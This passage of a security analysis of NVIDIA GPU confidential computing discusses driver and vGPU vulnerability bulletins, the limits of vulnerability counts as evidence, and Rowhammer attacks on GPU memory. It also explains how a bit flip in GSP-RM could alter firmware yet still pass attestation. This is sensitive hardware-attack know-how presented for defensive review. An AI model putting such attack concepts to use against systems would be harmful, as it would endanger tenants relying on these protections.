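Driver flaws are far more common. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* covers a May 2026 bulletin with 14 flaws, the worst of which scored 8.8. The September 30, 2026 bulletin listed 114 flaws, 98 in the display driver and 16 in vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines.

Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that the 98 flaws include some in firmware as well as in the driver's kernel code, but does not say which processors' firmware is affected. Some could be in GSP firmware, since it ships with the driver. HardverFokusz.hu says the update is for three older GPU generations, none of which has GPU-CC, while Security NEXT describes it as an update to the driver in general. Operators of H100s should check NVIDIA's bulletin for the affected branches.

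A flaw in the vGPU manager for Linux received the highest score, 9.9. The manager runs on the host, which a GPU-CC tenant already treats as hostile, so the flaw may matter less to that tenant than a lower-scored one in the driver inside its CVM.

Since October 1, 2026, NVIDIA has also published bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats. An operator could automatically check the versions in its attestation reports against each new bulletin.

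#### Why a short record is weak evidence

The number of published flaws depends heavily on how hard people look for them. The stack.watch page *NVIDIA*, which counts vulnerability records for all the company's products, lists 34 for 2024, 174 for 2025 and 418 for 2026 up to mid-November. More products, more researchers and better tools are more likely explanations for this twelvefold rise than worse software, and they suggest that many of the flaws existed before anyone reported them.

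Outsiders have had far less chance to examine the FSP and SEC2 than the driver. NVIDIA also assigns the vulnerability numbers for its own products, so if it finds and fixes a flaw before outsiders find it, they may never hear of it.

### Memory bit-flip attacks

Rowhammer is a hardware weakness that a firmware update may not be able to remove. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that reads the same rows often enough can disturb the charge in neighboring rows, flipping bits that it has no permission to change.

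Researchers applied Rowhammer to NVIDIA GPUs in 2025 and 2026 with attacks named GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. GPUHammer flipped bits in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card without GPU-CC. In a security notice published on July 10, 2025, and listed by Vulners, NVIDIA called Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue". The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory inside the chip package instead of GDDR6, so GPUHammer's result does not show that the same attack works on an H100. However, high-bandwidth memory is still DRAM, and its packaging does not make it immune.

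An attacker also has to run code on the GPU. In GPU-CC mode the host cannot directly read or write the Compute Protected Region (CPR), so it is harder for the host to hammer that memory. The more likely attacker is a malicious program in the tenant's own CVM, or another tenant if several tenants share the GPU.

Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, though several flips close together may defeat it. Software can reach the error-correction setting through the FSP, and the server's owner might be able to turn it off before the tenant arrives. A tenant that depends on error correction should check whether the attestation report covers this setting.

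Rowhammer should not affect code in the security processors' small internal memories, which normally use a different kind of circuit. GSP-RM is more exposed because GSP-FMC copies it into the GPU's main memory before starting it. A bit flipped there after the signature check could change the program without changing its recorded measurement, so the GPU would still pass attestation. A reviewer should ask NVIDIA how it protects that region and whether a tenant's program can ever use the rows next to it.
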